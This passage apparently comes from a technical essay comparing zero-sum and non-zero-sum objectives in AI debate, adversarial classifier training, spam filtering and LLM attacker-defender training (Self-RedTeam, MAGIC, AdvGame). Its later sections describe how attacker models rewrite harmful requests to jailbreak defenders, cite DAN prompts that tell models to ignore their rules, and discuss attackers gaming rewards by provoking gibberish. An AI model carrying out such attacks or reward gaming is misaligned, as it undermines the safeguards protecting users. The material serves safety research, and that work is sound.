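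The main result concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then chooses his best reply. If the model can answer the smaller claims and nearly all of its arguments are stable, Alice answers nearly all questions correctly in every such equilibrium. Bob needs only moderately more computation than Alice if each question splits into a small number of claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend giving Bob several training updates for each of Alice's, so that she always faces something close to a best reply.

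Their proof uses exact opposition to conclude that Bob's best reply leaves Alice with as little as possible. If Bob's payoff is −R plus a residual of at most δ, his best reply may leave her with up to 2δ more than that. Carrying this through the rest of the proof adds 2δρ^(d+1) to the bound on the share of questions she answers wrongly, where d is the depth of the debate. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, a residual of 0.001 adds 51 percentage points. To keep the addition below 5 points, the residual could be no more than about 0.0001, while the reward at stake in the final round can be as large as 1.

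The bound may be far from tight, but it shows that this protocol depends more than ordinary debate does on the debaters' payoffs being exactly opposed. The reward for an honest answer is 1/ρ^(d+1), or 1/256 in this example, so a small format or length penalty could easily exceed it. Hard limits on format and length would keep the payoffs at exactly R and −R.

### A test of the protocol

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) trained language models on a version of this protocol and found almost no learning. The models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages. The prover and the estimator both started as copies of the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, and later runs used models with three and eight billion parameters. A stronger model labelled the smaller claims as true or false.

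The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward stayed near or below zero, and the prover hardly changed from the starting model. In a sample debate, the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the original question, and the estimator gave probabilities close to 50% even though it had access to the passage.

The rewards in this test weren't R and −R. Guan and Hou trained the estimator to minimise its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth. They rewarded the prover for finding claims that the estimator had misjudged and for arguments that led to correct answers. Leaving that second reward aside, suppose the prover always identifies the direction of the estimator's error and receives a reward equal to the size of that error.

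| Estimator's error | Prover's reward | Estimator's reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The players rank these three outcomes in opposite order, but the outcomes don't lie on a line. The prover is indifferent between a certain error of 0.5 and an even chance of no error or an error of 1, while the estimator prefers the certain error. Here δ is 0.125, far too large for the bound above to guarantee anything. Rewarding the prover for correct answers takes the game further from the original protocol.

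But the departure from R and −R probably didn't cause the failure. The estimator does best under the Brier score by reporting its true beliefs, whatever the prover's objective. It also had labelled examples to learn from, yet it didn't learn to judge the claims. The prover changed too little to have discovered any shared interest.

Errors in the labels are a more likely cause. Guan and Hou found that the rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness, and vague or irrelevant claims made the labelling harder. Small models and short training runs may also have contributed. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn, not merely to the scale of the experiment. But the eight-billion-parameter run lasted only 120 iterations, and they list limited computing power among the likely reasons for the lack of learning.

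Guan and Hou also write that the agents learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative equilibria. That is hard to reconcile with a prover that barely moved from its starting point. A fairer test would use the payoffs R and −R, and begin with claims whose truth a program can check, as they suggest for future work. If the models still failed to learn, neither the judge's errors nor imperfectly opposed payoffs would explain the failure.

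## Adversarial training of classifiers

The min-max formula for adversarial training is exactly zero-sum in the loss L. Researchers have objected to it on two grounds. First, L is only a proxy for the classifier's error rate, which is what the trainer cares about, and an attack that raises L needn't cause an error. Second, people who attack real classifiers usually want something more specific than errors. A badly chosen loss can make a classifier look safer than it is. Assuming a hostile opponent lowers accuracy but doesn't invalidate the guarantee.

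### Cross-entropy and classification error

A classifier gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest one. Its error on an image is 1 if it picks the wrong class and 0 otherwise. Gradient methods can't minimise this error directly, because a tiny change in the network's weights usually leaves it unchanged. Trainers therefore minimise a smooth function instead, called a surrogate loss. The usual choice is cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. If the classifier is wrong, p is at most 1/2, so the cross-entropy is at least ln 2. Cross-entropy divided by ln 2 is therefore an upper bound on the error.

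Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) argued in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that an upper bound on classification error suits only the defender. Bringing the bound close to zero also brings the error close to zero, but an attacker who raises it may achieve nothing, because the bound can be high while the error is zero. The attacker should instead maximise a lower bound, which can be high only if the classifier is wrong. No smooth surrogate for the error can serve both the defender and the attacker.

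Their example compares two perturbations of the same image. With ten classes, the numbers might be as follows.

| | Probability of the true class | Highest probability of another class | Cross-entropy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation A | 0.11 | 0.10 | 2.21 | 0 |
| Perturbation B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 1 |

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks A, and the classifier still classifies the image correctly. A defender who cares only about errors also prefers A to B. The two players therefore aren't opposed even on pure outcomes, although the training code gives them rewards of L and −L.

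Maximising cross-entropy can miss an error only when there are at least three classes. With ten classes, a cross-entropy above ln 10, or 2.30, guarantees an error, because some other class must then have a higher probability than the true one. A cross-entropy below ln 2, or 0.69, guarantees a correct answer, and between these values the answer may be right or wrong. With two classes, both thresholds equal 0.69, so maximising cross-entropy finds an error whenever one exists.

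Robey and colleagues also give a case in which an attacker searches every permitted perturbation for the one that maximises cross-entropy and still fails to cause an error. A linear classifier assigns scores of 1, 0 and 0 to three classes, and the first is correct. The perturbation that maximises cross-entropy lowers the first score to 0.2 and leaves the other two at 0, so the classifier still picks the correct class. Another permitted perturbation gives scores of 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the classifier picks the third class, but cross-entropy is slightly lower (0.92 rather than 0.97) because the second class has become so unlikely.

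### Separate objectives for the attacker and the defender

The remedy is to give each player its own objective. Let f_j be the classifier's score for class j, and y the true class.

- The attacker chooses a permitted perturbation η and a wrong class j to maximise f_j(x + η) − f_y(x + η).
- The defender chooses the network's weights to minimise the average cross-entropy on the images that result.

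The attacker's objective, called the negative margin, is positive exactly when a wrong class outscores the true one, so maximising it finds an error if any permitted perturbation causes one. In the ten-class example, the negative margin measured in probabilities is −0.01 for A and 0.02 for B, so the attacker now picks B.

Robey and colleagues derive their non-zero-sum formulation from a zero-sum game, the min-max problem on classification error, where every error is a loss for the defender and an equal gain for the attacker. They accept the assumption that the attacker wants errors, but object to both players using the same surrogate for classification error.

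Their attack, BETA (short for Best Targeted Attack), searches as follows.

1. Start a separate perturbation for each wrong class.
2. Improve each one by projected gradient steps that raise the score of its class relative to the true class.
3. Keep the perturbation with the largest negative margin.

To train with BETA, the trainer then updates the network to reduce cross-entropy on the perturbed image. With ten classes, BETA takes nine searches per image rather than one.

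The experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and allowed the attacker to change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range. A conventionally trained classifier had 46.7% accuracy under a ten-step projected gradient attack on cross-entropy, and 43.6% under ten-step BETA. The result from the older attack had therefore overstated the classifier's robustness by about three percentage points, though BETA also ran nine times as many searches for an error.

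Training with BETA made less difference. The table shows accuracy on clean images and under APGD, a projected gradient attack that adjusts its own step size. The best checkpoint is the saved version that did best on separate validation images.

| Attack used in training | Clean images, best checkpoint | Under APGD, best checkpoint | Under APGD, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient, 10 steps | 83.7% | 44.4% | 42.6% |
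| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

In conventional adversarial training, accuracy under attack peaks and then falls as training continues, which is called robust overfitting. Training with BETA avoided almost all of this decline, but stopping conventional training at the right moment gives nearly the same robustness with much less computation. The size of the decline is also uncertain. It was about 2 points under APGD but 7 under the ten-step attack, even though APGD should be the stronger attack.

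Robey and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to the shared surrogate. Their comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because BETA changes both the attacker's objective and the number of searches. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) instead attributes the overfitting to the network memorising fragile features of the training images once the trainer lowers the learning rate.

When used to test nine leading trained classifiers, BETA came within 0.03 to 0.17 points of AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, and ran about five times faster. However, a version of APGD that also targets one wrong class at a time matched or slightly beat BETA on all nine. Attackers could therefore already avoid the problem with cross-entropy, and the 2023 paper's main contribution was to explain that problem.

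### Which losses rank classifiers correctly

Later theory asked when a surrogate ranks classifiers in the same order as their error under attack. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, proved that a loss does so for all data sets and classifiers only if it has the form

loss = b_y + a × error,

where a is positive and b_y depends only on the true label. The result closely resembles the affine theorem for strictly competitive games. A simplified version of the argument, without an attacker, takes three steps.

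1. Two classifiers that are both right on an image have the same error, so they must have the same loss. The loss therefore can't depend on how confident a correct classifier is.
2. By the same reasoning, the loss can't depend on how confident a wrong classifier is.
3. Take one image from each of two classes. A classifier that errs only on the first image has the same average error as one that errs only on the second. Their losses must match too, so an error adds the same amount a for every label.

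Cross-entropy fails at step 1 because it keeps falling as a correct classifier becomes more confident, so it can rank a classifier above one that makes fewer errors. Suppose that under the worst permitted attack, one two-class classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.51 on every image, while another gives it 0.49 on 90% of images and 0.99 on the rest. The first is never wrong and the second is wrong 90% of the time, yet the second has the lower average cross-entropy, 0.64 compared with 0.67. Le and colleagues prove that a surrogate such as cross-entropy can rank a classifier with an error rate arbitrarily close to 100% above one that makes no errors. They also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 classifiers in which the one with the lower cross-entropy had the higher error rate.

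This limits Robey and colleagues' remedy, in which the defender still minimises cross-entropy. An upper bound is informative only when it is low. In the example, a cross-entropy of 0.64 implies only that the error rate is at most 93%.

Training may still work if it gets close enough to the lowest possible loss. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) studies this question for two classes. No convex loss, including cross-entropy, works for every distribution of data, but the known counterexample is unusual. Both classes have the same distribution, so either label is equally likely for any image, and an attacker can move any image to a central point. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time. One that answers differently only at the central point is wrong every time, because the attacker can always make it give the wrong answer.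 If both classifiers give scores close to zero, both have surrogate losses close to the minimum.

Frank proves that, under mild conditions on the loss, the excess error under attack falls at least in proportion to the excess loss if the label can still be predicted better than a coin toss, by a fixed margin, under an optimal attack. "Excess" means the amount above the lowest value any classifier could achieve. A real network may never get near that minimum, and the theorem doesn't cover the cases with three or more classes where the attacker's choice of surrogate causes problems.

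### Failures in exactly zero-sum games

Adversarial training can also fail when the players are exactly opposed and the attacker optimises perfectly. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) studies a linear classifier whose loss is the attacker's payoff. Some features are fragile, meaning the attacker can shift them far enough to reverse which class they indicate. For example, if a feature averages 0.01 in one class and −0.01 in the other, an attacker who can shift it by 0.02 can swap the two averages.

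1. The classifier gives the feature a positive weight.
2. The attacker shifts it against the classifier, so the first class now averages −0.01.
3. The trainer fits a new classifier to the attacked data, and the weight becomes negative.
4. The attacker shifts the feature the other way, so the first class averages 0.03, and the next classifier has a positive weight again.

If the data contain enough fragile features, this cycle never converges. The game still has an equilibrium, in which the attacker shifts the feature by only 0.01, which makes it useless, and the classifier ignores it. Balcan and colleagues prove that the classifier is the same in every equilibrium and gives no weight to any fragile feature.

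They tested this on artificial data with 2,000 fragile features and one feature that the attacker couldn't reverse, which indicated the right class 70% of the time. Alternating between attack and retraining produced a classifier with 100% accuracy on clean data and 0% under attack. They then put the formula for the worst attack directly into the loss and minimised that, which gave 70% accuracy both on clean data and under attack. The rewards were zero-sum with both methods, so the failure came from the order in which the attacker and classifier updated.

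It is less clear how far this applies to ordinary training. In a test on handwritten zeros and ones, the two methods did about equally well when the trainer made only one gradient update after each attack, but alternating training fell behind as the number of updates per attack rose. Trainers of neural networks commonly make one update per batch of attacks, so the cycling may be milder in practice.

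Committing to a single classifier may also sacrifice robustness. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proves that approximate equilibria exist when both the classifier and the attacker can randomise, and suggests that a randomised classifier could be substantially more robust. A trainer who deploys one fixed network gives up that advantage even if the game is exactly zero-sum.

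### Spam filters and senders

The objection that opponents have their own aims predates these results. In *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) pointed out that a fraudster who wants to profit from stolen account details isn't trying to minimise an email provider's accuracy. They considered the minimax strategy too pessimistic for such cases and modelled spam filtering as a game in which each player has its own cost function.

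In one version, the filter estimates the probability p that a message is spam. A single player represents all senders, honest and abusive.

| Message | Filter's cost | Sender's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | −ln p | −ln(1 − p) |
| Legitimate | −ln(1 − p) | −ln(1 − p) |

The sender's loss also includes a term proportional to the squared size of its changes to messages, and the filter's loss includes a penalty for large weights. The losses on spam are the same pair of logarithms that gives debaters a shared interest in an undecided judge. On legitimate messages, the filter and sender have the same interest, since both have a lower loss when the message is delivered.

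This game can have several equilibria that aren't interchangeable, but Brückner and colleagues prove that there is only one if the two penalties are strong enough. When every message is weighted equally, it is enough for the product of their strengths to be at least 1. In their experiments, the algorithm still found a single equilibrium when the product was a quarter of that threshold, but not always when it was an eighth.

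They compared the resulting filters with ordinary ones on mail from an email provider. The scores are F-measures, which combine the share of spam caught with the share of flagged messages that are spam.

| Filter | Sender doesn't adapt | Sender plays the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 0.957 | 0.912 |
| Equilibrium logistic regression | 0.924 | 0.925 |

The adapting sender was a simulation that followed the model's assumptions, which favours the equilibrium filter. Brückner and colleagues therefore also tested filters on real mail that arrived after the training data, using 20 successive periods in each of four collections. Their two equilibrium filters did significantly better than a worst-case filter in 57 of the 80 periods. One did significantly worse in five periods and the other in three.

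This is evidence for modelling the sender, but it doesn't show that a zero-sum payoff caused the worse result, because the filters differed in their assumptions about both the sender's aims and the sender's options. In the worst-case filter's model, the sender could only delete up to 25 words from a message, whereas in the equilibrium filters' models the sender could also add words. The researchers also couldn't estimate the cost of rewriting from recent mail and had to set it by judgement.

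### The price of preparing for every attack

Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries with Incentives*, measured what image classifiers lose when they are trained to expect the worst from an opponent. The opponents in the paper gain only from particular mistakes. Someone who tampers with road signs might want a car to read a stop sign as a yield sign, but gain nothing if it confuses two kinds of turn. For each true class, the opponent has a list of the wrong classes it would benefit from. A full adversary benefits from any mistake, so on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, its list contains all nine wrong ones.

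| Useful wrong classes per true class | Accuracy of an adversarially trained model |
|---|---|
| 9 (full adversary) | 45.5% |
| 3 | 58.5% on average |
| 1 | 69.9% on average |
| 0 (clean images) | 79.8% |

A normally trained model scores 93.1% on clean images and 0% against the full adversary. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images by 13.3 points, so it makes the model less accurate if no attacks come.

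Accuracy rose from 45.5% to 69.9% only because opponents with narrower aims do less damage, so the increase doesn't measure the accuracy lost through pessimism. To measure that loss, Ehrenberg and colleagues trained other models against the opponent's actual aims. This raised accuracy by 6 to 10 points on average against opponents with one useful target per class, with the larger gains against weaker opponents. The gain was only about 3 points against opponents with many useful targets.

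A trainer rarely knows the opponent's exact targets, but may know their general type. CIFAR-10 contains animals and vehicles, so an opponent might want mistakes within a category, such as a dog classified as a cat, or across categories, such as a dog classified as a truck. The next table compares ResNet-18 models trained against different opponents.

| Opponent assumed in training | Clean images | Against that opponent | Adversarially trained model against that opponent | Against a full adversary |
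|---|---|---|---|---|
| One known target per class | 90.6% | 76.6% | 68.6% | 30.2% |
| Any target in the other category | 85.1% | 73.4% | 67.4% | 33.4% |
| Any target in the same category | 78.9% | 52.5% | 49.6% | 40.7% |
| Full adversary | 79.8% | 45.5% | 45.5% | 45.5% |

A narrower assumption about the attacks helps more if it is right and hurts more if it is wrong. Knowing that attacks stay within a category helps little, because those are already the hardest attacks for adversarial training to defend against.

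Some of the gains reported for road signs are less certain. Training for same-category attacks appeared to raise accuracy from 55.4% to 64.9%, but Ehrenberg and colleagues used a different batch size for each method, after finding that each worked poorly with the other's. When the model trained for same-category attacks used the adversarially trained model's batch size, its accuracy was 57.0%, a gain of only 1.6 points.

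### When the guess is wrong

An opponent who knows which attacks the trainer ignored can do even more damage. Using another network design, Ehrenberg and colleagues trained a model only against attacks that cross categories, then attacked it within categories. It scored 23.8%, compared with 46.4% for an adversarially trained model.

A trainer can hedge by mixing random opponents with the expected one. When opponents had one target per class, this kept some of the gain from guessing the opponent correctly, even when 80% of the training opponents were random. But if the guess was wrong, then against the worst such opponent, no mix protected the model as well as adversarial training did.

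Past attacks can improve the guess about what an opponent wants. When Ehrenberg and colleagues could see the perturbations an opponent had used, they recovered its full list of useful targets, given the number of targets per class. This works only if future opponents want the same things. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) takes a related approach in repeated games, where the learner starts with a probability distribution over possible opponents and maximises its own expected payoff. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) uses no such distribution, and its learner prepares for the worst case among the remaining possibilities.

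### What the worst case guarantees

Unlike these alternatives, the min-max model gives a lower bound on a classifier's accuracy that holds whatever the opponent wants. Any perturbation the opponent chooses is also available to the attacker in the min-max problem, so accuracy against that opponent can't be lower than accuracy against the worst permitted attack. Ehrenberg and colleagues accept this and call adversarial training "safer" for that reason. The guarantee also covers opponents who sometimes help the classifier. For example, a seller who wants a product to look more valuable may alter a photograph that the classifier had undervalued and so correct the mistake.

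The running example has the same structure. Alice's security strategy earns her 0.633 whatever Bob's aims are. Always giving a flawed answer would earn her 0.7 if Bob always bluffs, but only 0.3 if he checks. She therefore loses 0.067 if she wrongly assumes that Bob opposes her, and 0.333 if she wrongly assumes that he bluffs.

The guarantee applies only to the permitted perturbations. A classifier trained against small changes to every pixel may still fail if an opponent makes larger changes or changes of another kind, and a more accurate model of the opponent's aims wouldn't help. The guarantee also depends on finding the worst permitted perturbation. Ehrenberg and colleagues obtained the figure of 45.5% with a 20-step projected gradient attack. On similar classifiers, Robey and colleagues found that BETA lowered accuracy by three or four percentage points more than a ten-step attack of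 that kind, so the model's guaranteed accuracy is probably somewhat below 45.5%.

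## Attackers and defenders that are language models

When the attacker is a language model, the obvious reward for it is the defender's reward with the sign reversed, which makes the game zero-sum. Two recent systems, Self-RedTeam and MAGIC, use that reward with a few extra terms, while a third, AdvGame, uses a different reward by design. All three make models harder to attack, but no published experiment changes only the attacker's reward, so the effect of choosing a zero-sum reward has not been measured.

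Each system starts from a seed, a plain request that is either harmful or benign. The attacker rewrites the seed without changing its intent, and the defender replies to the rewritten prompt without seeing the seed. The defender should refuse harmful requests and answer benign ones. The attacker earns reward when the defender gets this wrong.

### Self-RedTeam's rewards

In Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues train one model as both attacker and defender. A classifier labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. The defender gains h for a harmless reply and loses h for a harmful one. It also gains f for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a benign one, and loses f otherwise. The attacker receives the negative of the defender's total.

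| Prompt | Reply | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | h + f |
| Harmful | Harmless reply that isn't a refusal | h − f |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −h − f |
| Benign | Harmless answer | h + f |
| Benign | Refusal | h − f |
| Benign | Harmful answer | −h + f |

The training code also adds the format and revision terms that Liu and colleagues interpret as constraints.

If f were larger than h, a harmful answer to a benign prompt would score higher than a refusal. A harmless answer would still score highest, so a defender that always found the best reply would be safe, but one that was still learning might not be.

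### The safety theorem

Liu and colleagues prove that the defender's reply to every prompt is safe at a Nash equilibrium, using a simpler score, r. An unsafe reply scores −1, a safe one scores between 0 and 1, and a refusal scores 0. The proof relies on the attacker switching to any prompt that draws an unsafe reply, and this step needs opposed rewards. If the attacker's reward ignores dangerous medical advice, the attacker has no reason to send a prompt that draws such advice. If it never sends one, the defender's reward doesn't depend on how it would reply, so the fault can remain at equilibrium. A user may still send such a prompt after the model is released.

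However, the proof doesn't need the attacker's and defender's rewards to be exact opposites. At equilibrium, the defender gives only safe replies to the prompts the attacker sends, because refusing a prompt would earn it more than replying unsafely. The attacker's equilibrium reward therefore comes entirely from safe replies. If every unsafe reply would earn the attacker more than any safe one, it would switch to any prompt that drew an unsafe reply.

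Suppose the attacker's reward is −r plus a residual of size at most δ. The attacker then gets at least 1 − δ for an unsafe reply and at most δ for a safe one. If the defender always gives the same reply to the same prompt, the theorem holds whenever δ is below 1/2. If the defender randomises, its average score on any prompt is at least −2δ. A small format bonus therefore weakens this guarantee only slightly, but a reward that ignores a whole category of harm has a δ of at least 1/2 and can break it.

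A safe defender may still be useless. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) shows that the theorem's game has one equilibrium in which the defender refuses everything and another in which it answers every benign request well. In both, the attacker sends only prompts on which no reply can score above 0. The defender's average score is 0 in both, because every equilibrium of a zero-sum game gives a player the same average score, so a trainer can't tell from that score which equilibrium the model has reached.

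The rewards that Liu and colleagues actually use make constant refusal less stable, because an attacker facing a defender that always refuses would gain 2f by sending a benign prompt instead of a harmful one. The training data also contain equal numbers of harmful and benign seeds, and half of each reach the defender unchanged. The defender therefore practises on benign requests even if the attacker never learns to exploit refusals.

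### MAGIC's guarantee for each reply

Wen, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *MAGIC* that if the defender randomises its replies, the theorem guarantees safety only on average. For a prompt that the attacker never sends, the defender might give an excellent reply half the time, scoring 1, and an unsafe one half the time, scoring −1. The average is 0, so the attacker gains nothing by sending the prompt, and the pair of strategies can still be an equilibrium.

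Wen and colleagues treat the interaction as a sequential game and use a stricter condition, subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender's strategy to be a best reply to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Their proof considers each prompt separately.

1. Some refusal or other safe reply scores at least 0, so the best average score on this prompt is at least 0.
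2. A best reply puts probability only on the highest-scoring texts, because moving probability from a worse text to a better one would raise the average.
3. Every text that the defender might write therefore scores at least 0.

In the example above, the defender would drop the unsafe reply and always give the excellent one.

This proof doesn't use the attacker's reward. MAGIC's attacker receives the negative of the defender's reward, plus a format reward, but the defender would be equally safe against an attacker with any other reward, as long as the defender gave the best reply to every prompt. The stronger guarantee comes from assuming that the defender does this even on prompts that may never arise in training.

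Training also penalizes drift from a reference model, so even an optimal defender has some chance of giving any reply that the reference model might give. The guarantee is therefore only that unsafe replies are unlikely. Suppose the reference model gives an unsafe reply half the time, a safe reply scores 1 point more, and the penalty has strength 0.1. The optimal defender then gives the unsafe reply about once in 22,000 attempts.

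### AdvGame and the gibberish argument

Paulus and colleagues argue that a zero-sum reward makes the attacker's task too easy. Their defender is meant to deflect harmful requests by giving safe information on a related subject. A gibberish reply is neither a good deflection nor a useful answer, so the defender scores badly for any seed. A zero-sum attacker can therefore succeed by provoking gibberish, without getting the defender to reveal anything harmful.

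AdvGame instead swaps the criteria for harmful and benign seeds. The defender earns reward for deflecting on harmful seeds and complying on benign ones, and the attacker earns reward when the defender does the opposite. The following illustrative scores show the difference for a harmful seed. The defender's scores follow the judge's instructions, which put unreadable text and direct answers in the same lowest band.

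| Defender's reply | Defender's score | Zero-sum attacker's score | AdvGame attacker's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful deflection | 9 | −9 | 1 |
| Flat refusal | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| Harmful answer | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zero-sum attacker scores the same for gibberish as for a harmful answer, while AdvGame's attacker scores much higher for the harmful answer. Both of AdvGame's players also score higher for a helpful deflection than for gibberish, so they share an interest in readable text. A flat line fits the two players' scores at least as well as any downward-sloping one, so the general bounds for nearly zero-sum games don't help here.

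The narrower argument behind the safety theorem still works for harmful answers, because AdvGame's attacker gets a higher reward for them than for any safe reply. It doesn't work for gibberish, because the attacker has no reason to look for prompts that cause it. The defender may therefore go on producing gibberish in response to those prompts, which makes the model less reliable but not dangerous.

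The zero-sum form only partly causes the gibberish problem. A trainer could keep the rewards opposed and still give the defender a higher score for gibberish than for a harmful answer. Self-RedTeam already does this, provided its classifier labels gibberish as harmless. On a harmful prompt, gibberish then earns the defender h − f and a harmful answer earns it −h − f, so the attacker gains 2h more from the harmful answer. But on a benign prompt, gibberish would earn the defender the full h + f, because none of the three labels measures quality.

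AdvGame's judge compares two texts instead of scoring each one separately. It picks the better of two replies to train the defender, and the better of two rewrites of a seed prompt to train the attacker, judging the rewrites by the replies they get. Paulus and colleagues argue that language models are more reliable at comparing texts than at scoring them, and that comparisons are harder for a model in training to exploit. The judge always picks a rewrite that preserves the seed prompt's meaning over one that changes it.

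The attacker and defender also have separate weights. Paulus and colleagues reason that a model able to write harmful attacks when prompted can't be a safe defender.

### Which prompts the defender trains on

Paulus and colleagues observe that the defender's task splits into a separate problem for each prompt. If nothing restricts what the defender can learn, its best reply to a prompt doesn't depend on how often the attacker sends it. The drift penalty doesn't change this, because it too applies to each prompt separately.

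Alice and Bob's game is different because Bob must decide whether to check an answer without knowing if it is flawed, so how often he should check depends on how often Alice gives flawed answers. If he could see which answers were flawed, he would check all of those and bluff against the rest, regardless of how often Alice gave flawed ones.

An unrestricted defender that had fully learned its best reply to every prompt would end up the same whether the attacker's reward was zero-sum, swapped or constant. In practice, the attacker's reward matters because it determines which prompts the defender trains on. AdvGame trains for at most 1,000 steps, with 32 seeds per step and two prompts per seed, or 64,000 prompts in total. If one in every 10,000 of the attacker's prompts is of a certain kind, the defender trains on about six of them. If the attacker's reward raises that rate to one in 100, the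 defender trains on about 640.

The gibberish argument is probably best understood as a point about what happens during training, before the players reach equilibrium. At an exact zero-sum equilibrium, provoking gibberish wouldn't work, because the defender would do better to refuse. But while the defender is still learning, an attacker that can win easily by provoking gibberish may spend much of its training doing so, leaving the defender with little practice at recognising harmful requests.

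Opposed rewards don't guarantee varied prompts either. Liu and colleagues found that an attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86% of its attacks. Their own attacker, trained through self-play, didn't use any one tactic in more than 30% of its attacks, because the defender kept learning to resist whatever had worked before.

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained separate attacker and defender models whose rewards on harmful requests add up to 1, apart from extra terms. The attacker's prompts became less varied over training, and two techniques meant to prevent this didn't solve the problem. They warn that the loss of variety may leave the defender weak against unfamiliar attacks.

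Prompt coverage affects helpfulness as well as safety. One test includes benign requests worded to look like attacks. Wen and colleagues' defender answered only 50% of these when it was trained without any rewritten prompts, while the full system answered 97%.

The attacker's reward can also affect the defender's best reply directly when the model lacks the capacity to learn the best reply to every prompt and has to favour the most frequent ones. The same can happen when the prompt doesn't reveal whether the seed was harmful. In AdvGame and MAGIC, the right behaviour depends on the seed, which the defender never sees.

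Suppose harmful and benign seeds are equally common, and the attacker turns 60% of the harmful ones and 30% of the benign ones into the same question about opening a locked car. The question then comes from a harmful seed two thirds of the time, so the defender should deflect. If the percentages are reversed, it should answer. For ambiguous prompts like this, the defender is in the same position as Bob, and its best reply depends on the attacker's strategy. Self-RedTeam avoids most of this problem because it grades the rewritten prompt, which the defender can read.

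### Safety and usefulness in tests

Liu and colleagues tested Self-RedTeam on five models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. On the disguised harmful requests in WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful and benign requests, training reduced the share that drew a harmful reply from 86% to 49% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from 68% to 21% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The Llama model's compliance with benign requests worded like attacks fell from 98% to 94%. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, fell from 25% to 21%, while the Qwen model's rose from 33% to 35%.

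Both later papers compared their system with Self-RedTeam on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, using the weights Liu and colleagues released. The first four rows below give the percentage of harmful requests on which the attack succeeded, so lower is better. The last two give the percentage of benign requests that the model answered.

| Test | Original model (AdvGame paper) | Self-RedTeam (AdvGame paper) | AdvGame | Original model (MAGIC paper) | Self-RedTeam (MAGIC paper) | MAGIC |
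|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 | 36.3 | 23.7 | 5.5 |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 | 70.1 | 44.2 | 19.8 |
| DAN | 36.3 | 36.3 | 10.3 | 32.7 | 32.3 | 4.3 |
| WildGuardTest | 38.6 | 22.0 | 1.2 | 36.5 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| WildJailbreak, benign | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 99.2 | 98.0 | 96.8 |
| XSTest, benign | 82.4 | 82.8 | 81.2 | 94.0 | 90.4 | 94.5 |

AdvGame and MAGIC both did much better than Self-RedTeam, although MAGIC's rewards are opposed and AdvGame's aren't. AdvGame did better on WildJailbreak, and MAGIC did better on DAN, a set of prompts that tell a model to ignore its rules. The papers used different judges, so small differences between their scores mean little. Wen and colleagues also trained MAGIC with the same classifier that graded it in these tests, which may have inflated its scores.

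AdvGame's advantage is larger against automated attacks that adapt to the model they target. Two such attacks that produce readable prompts succeeded against AdvGame on 7% and 10% of HarmBench requests. In tests by Wen and colleagues, the same two succeeded against MAGIC on 25% and 36%. A third attack, which produces unreadable text, succeeded slightly more often against AdvGame (25%) than against Self-RedTeam (23%). Paulus and colleagues designed AdvGame to resist only readable attacks.

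The safest models weren't always the most useful. AdvGame raised the Qwen model's score on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended replies, from 55.5 to 61.3, and the Llama model's from 33.6 to 41.0. But after training, the Llama model answered only 70% of WildJailbreak's benign requests, down from 99%, and attacks from the DAN set still succeeded 42% of the time. MAGIC left the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's AlpacaEval 2 win rate almost unchanged at 33%, but lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's from 38% to 31%.

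### The missing experiment

AdvGame got better results than Self-RedTeam, but this doesn't show that a zero-sum reward is harmful, because the two systems also differ in their weights, judge and learning algorithm. Paulus and colleagues tested several variations of AdvGame on the Qwen model. Every variation that rewarded the attacker for breaking the defender used the swapped criteria for that reward.

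| Version | HarmBench attacks that succeed | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | DAN attacks that succeed | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 61.3 |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% | 61.8 |
| Judge scores each reply separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% | 56.3 |
| No averaging of weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% | 60.6 |
| GRPO in place of preference learning | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% | 51.5 |
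| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% | 52.2 |

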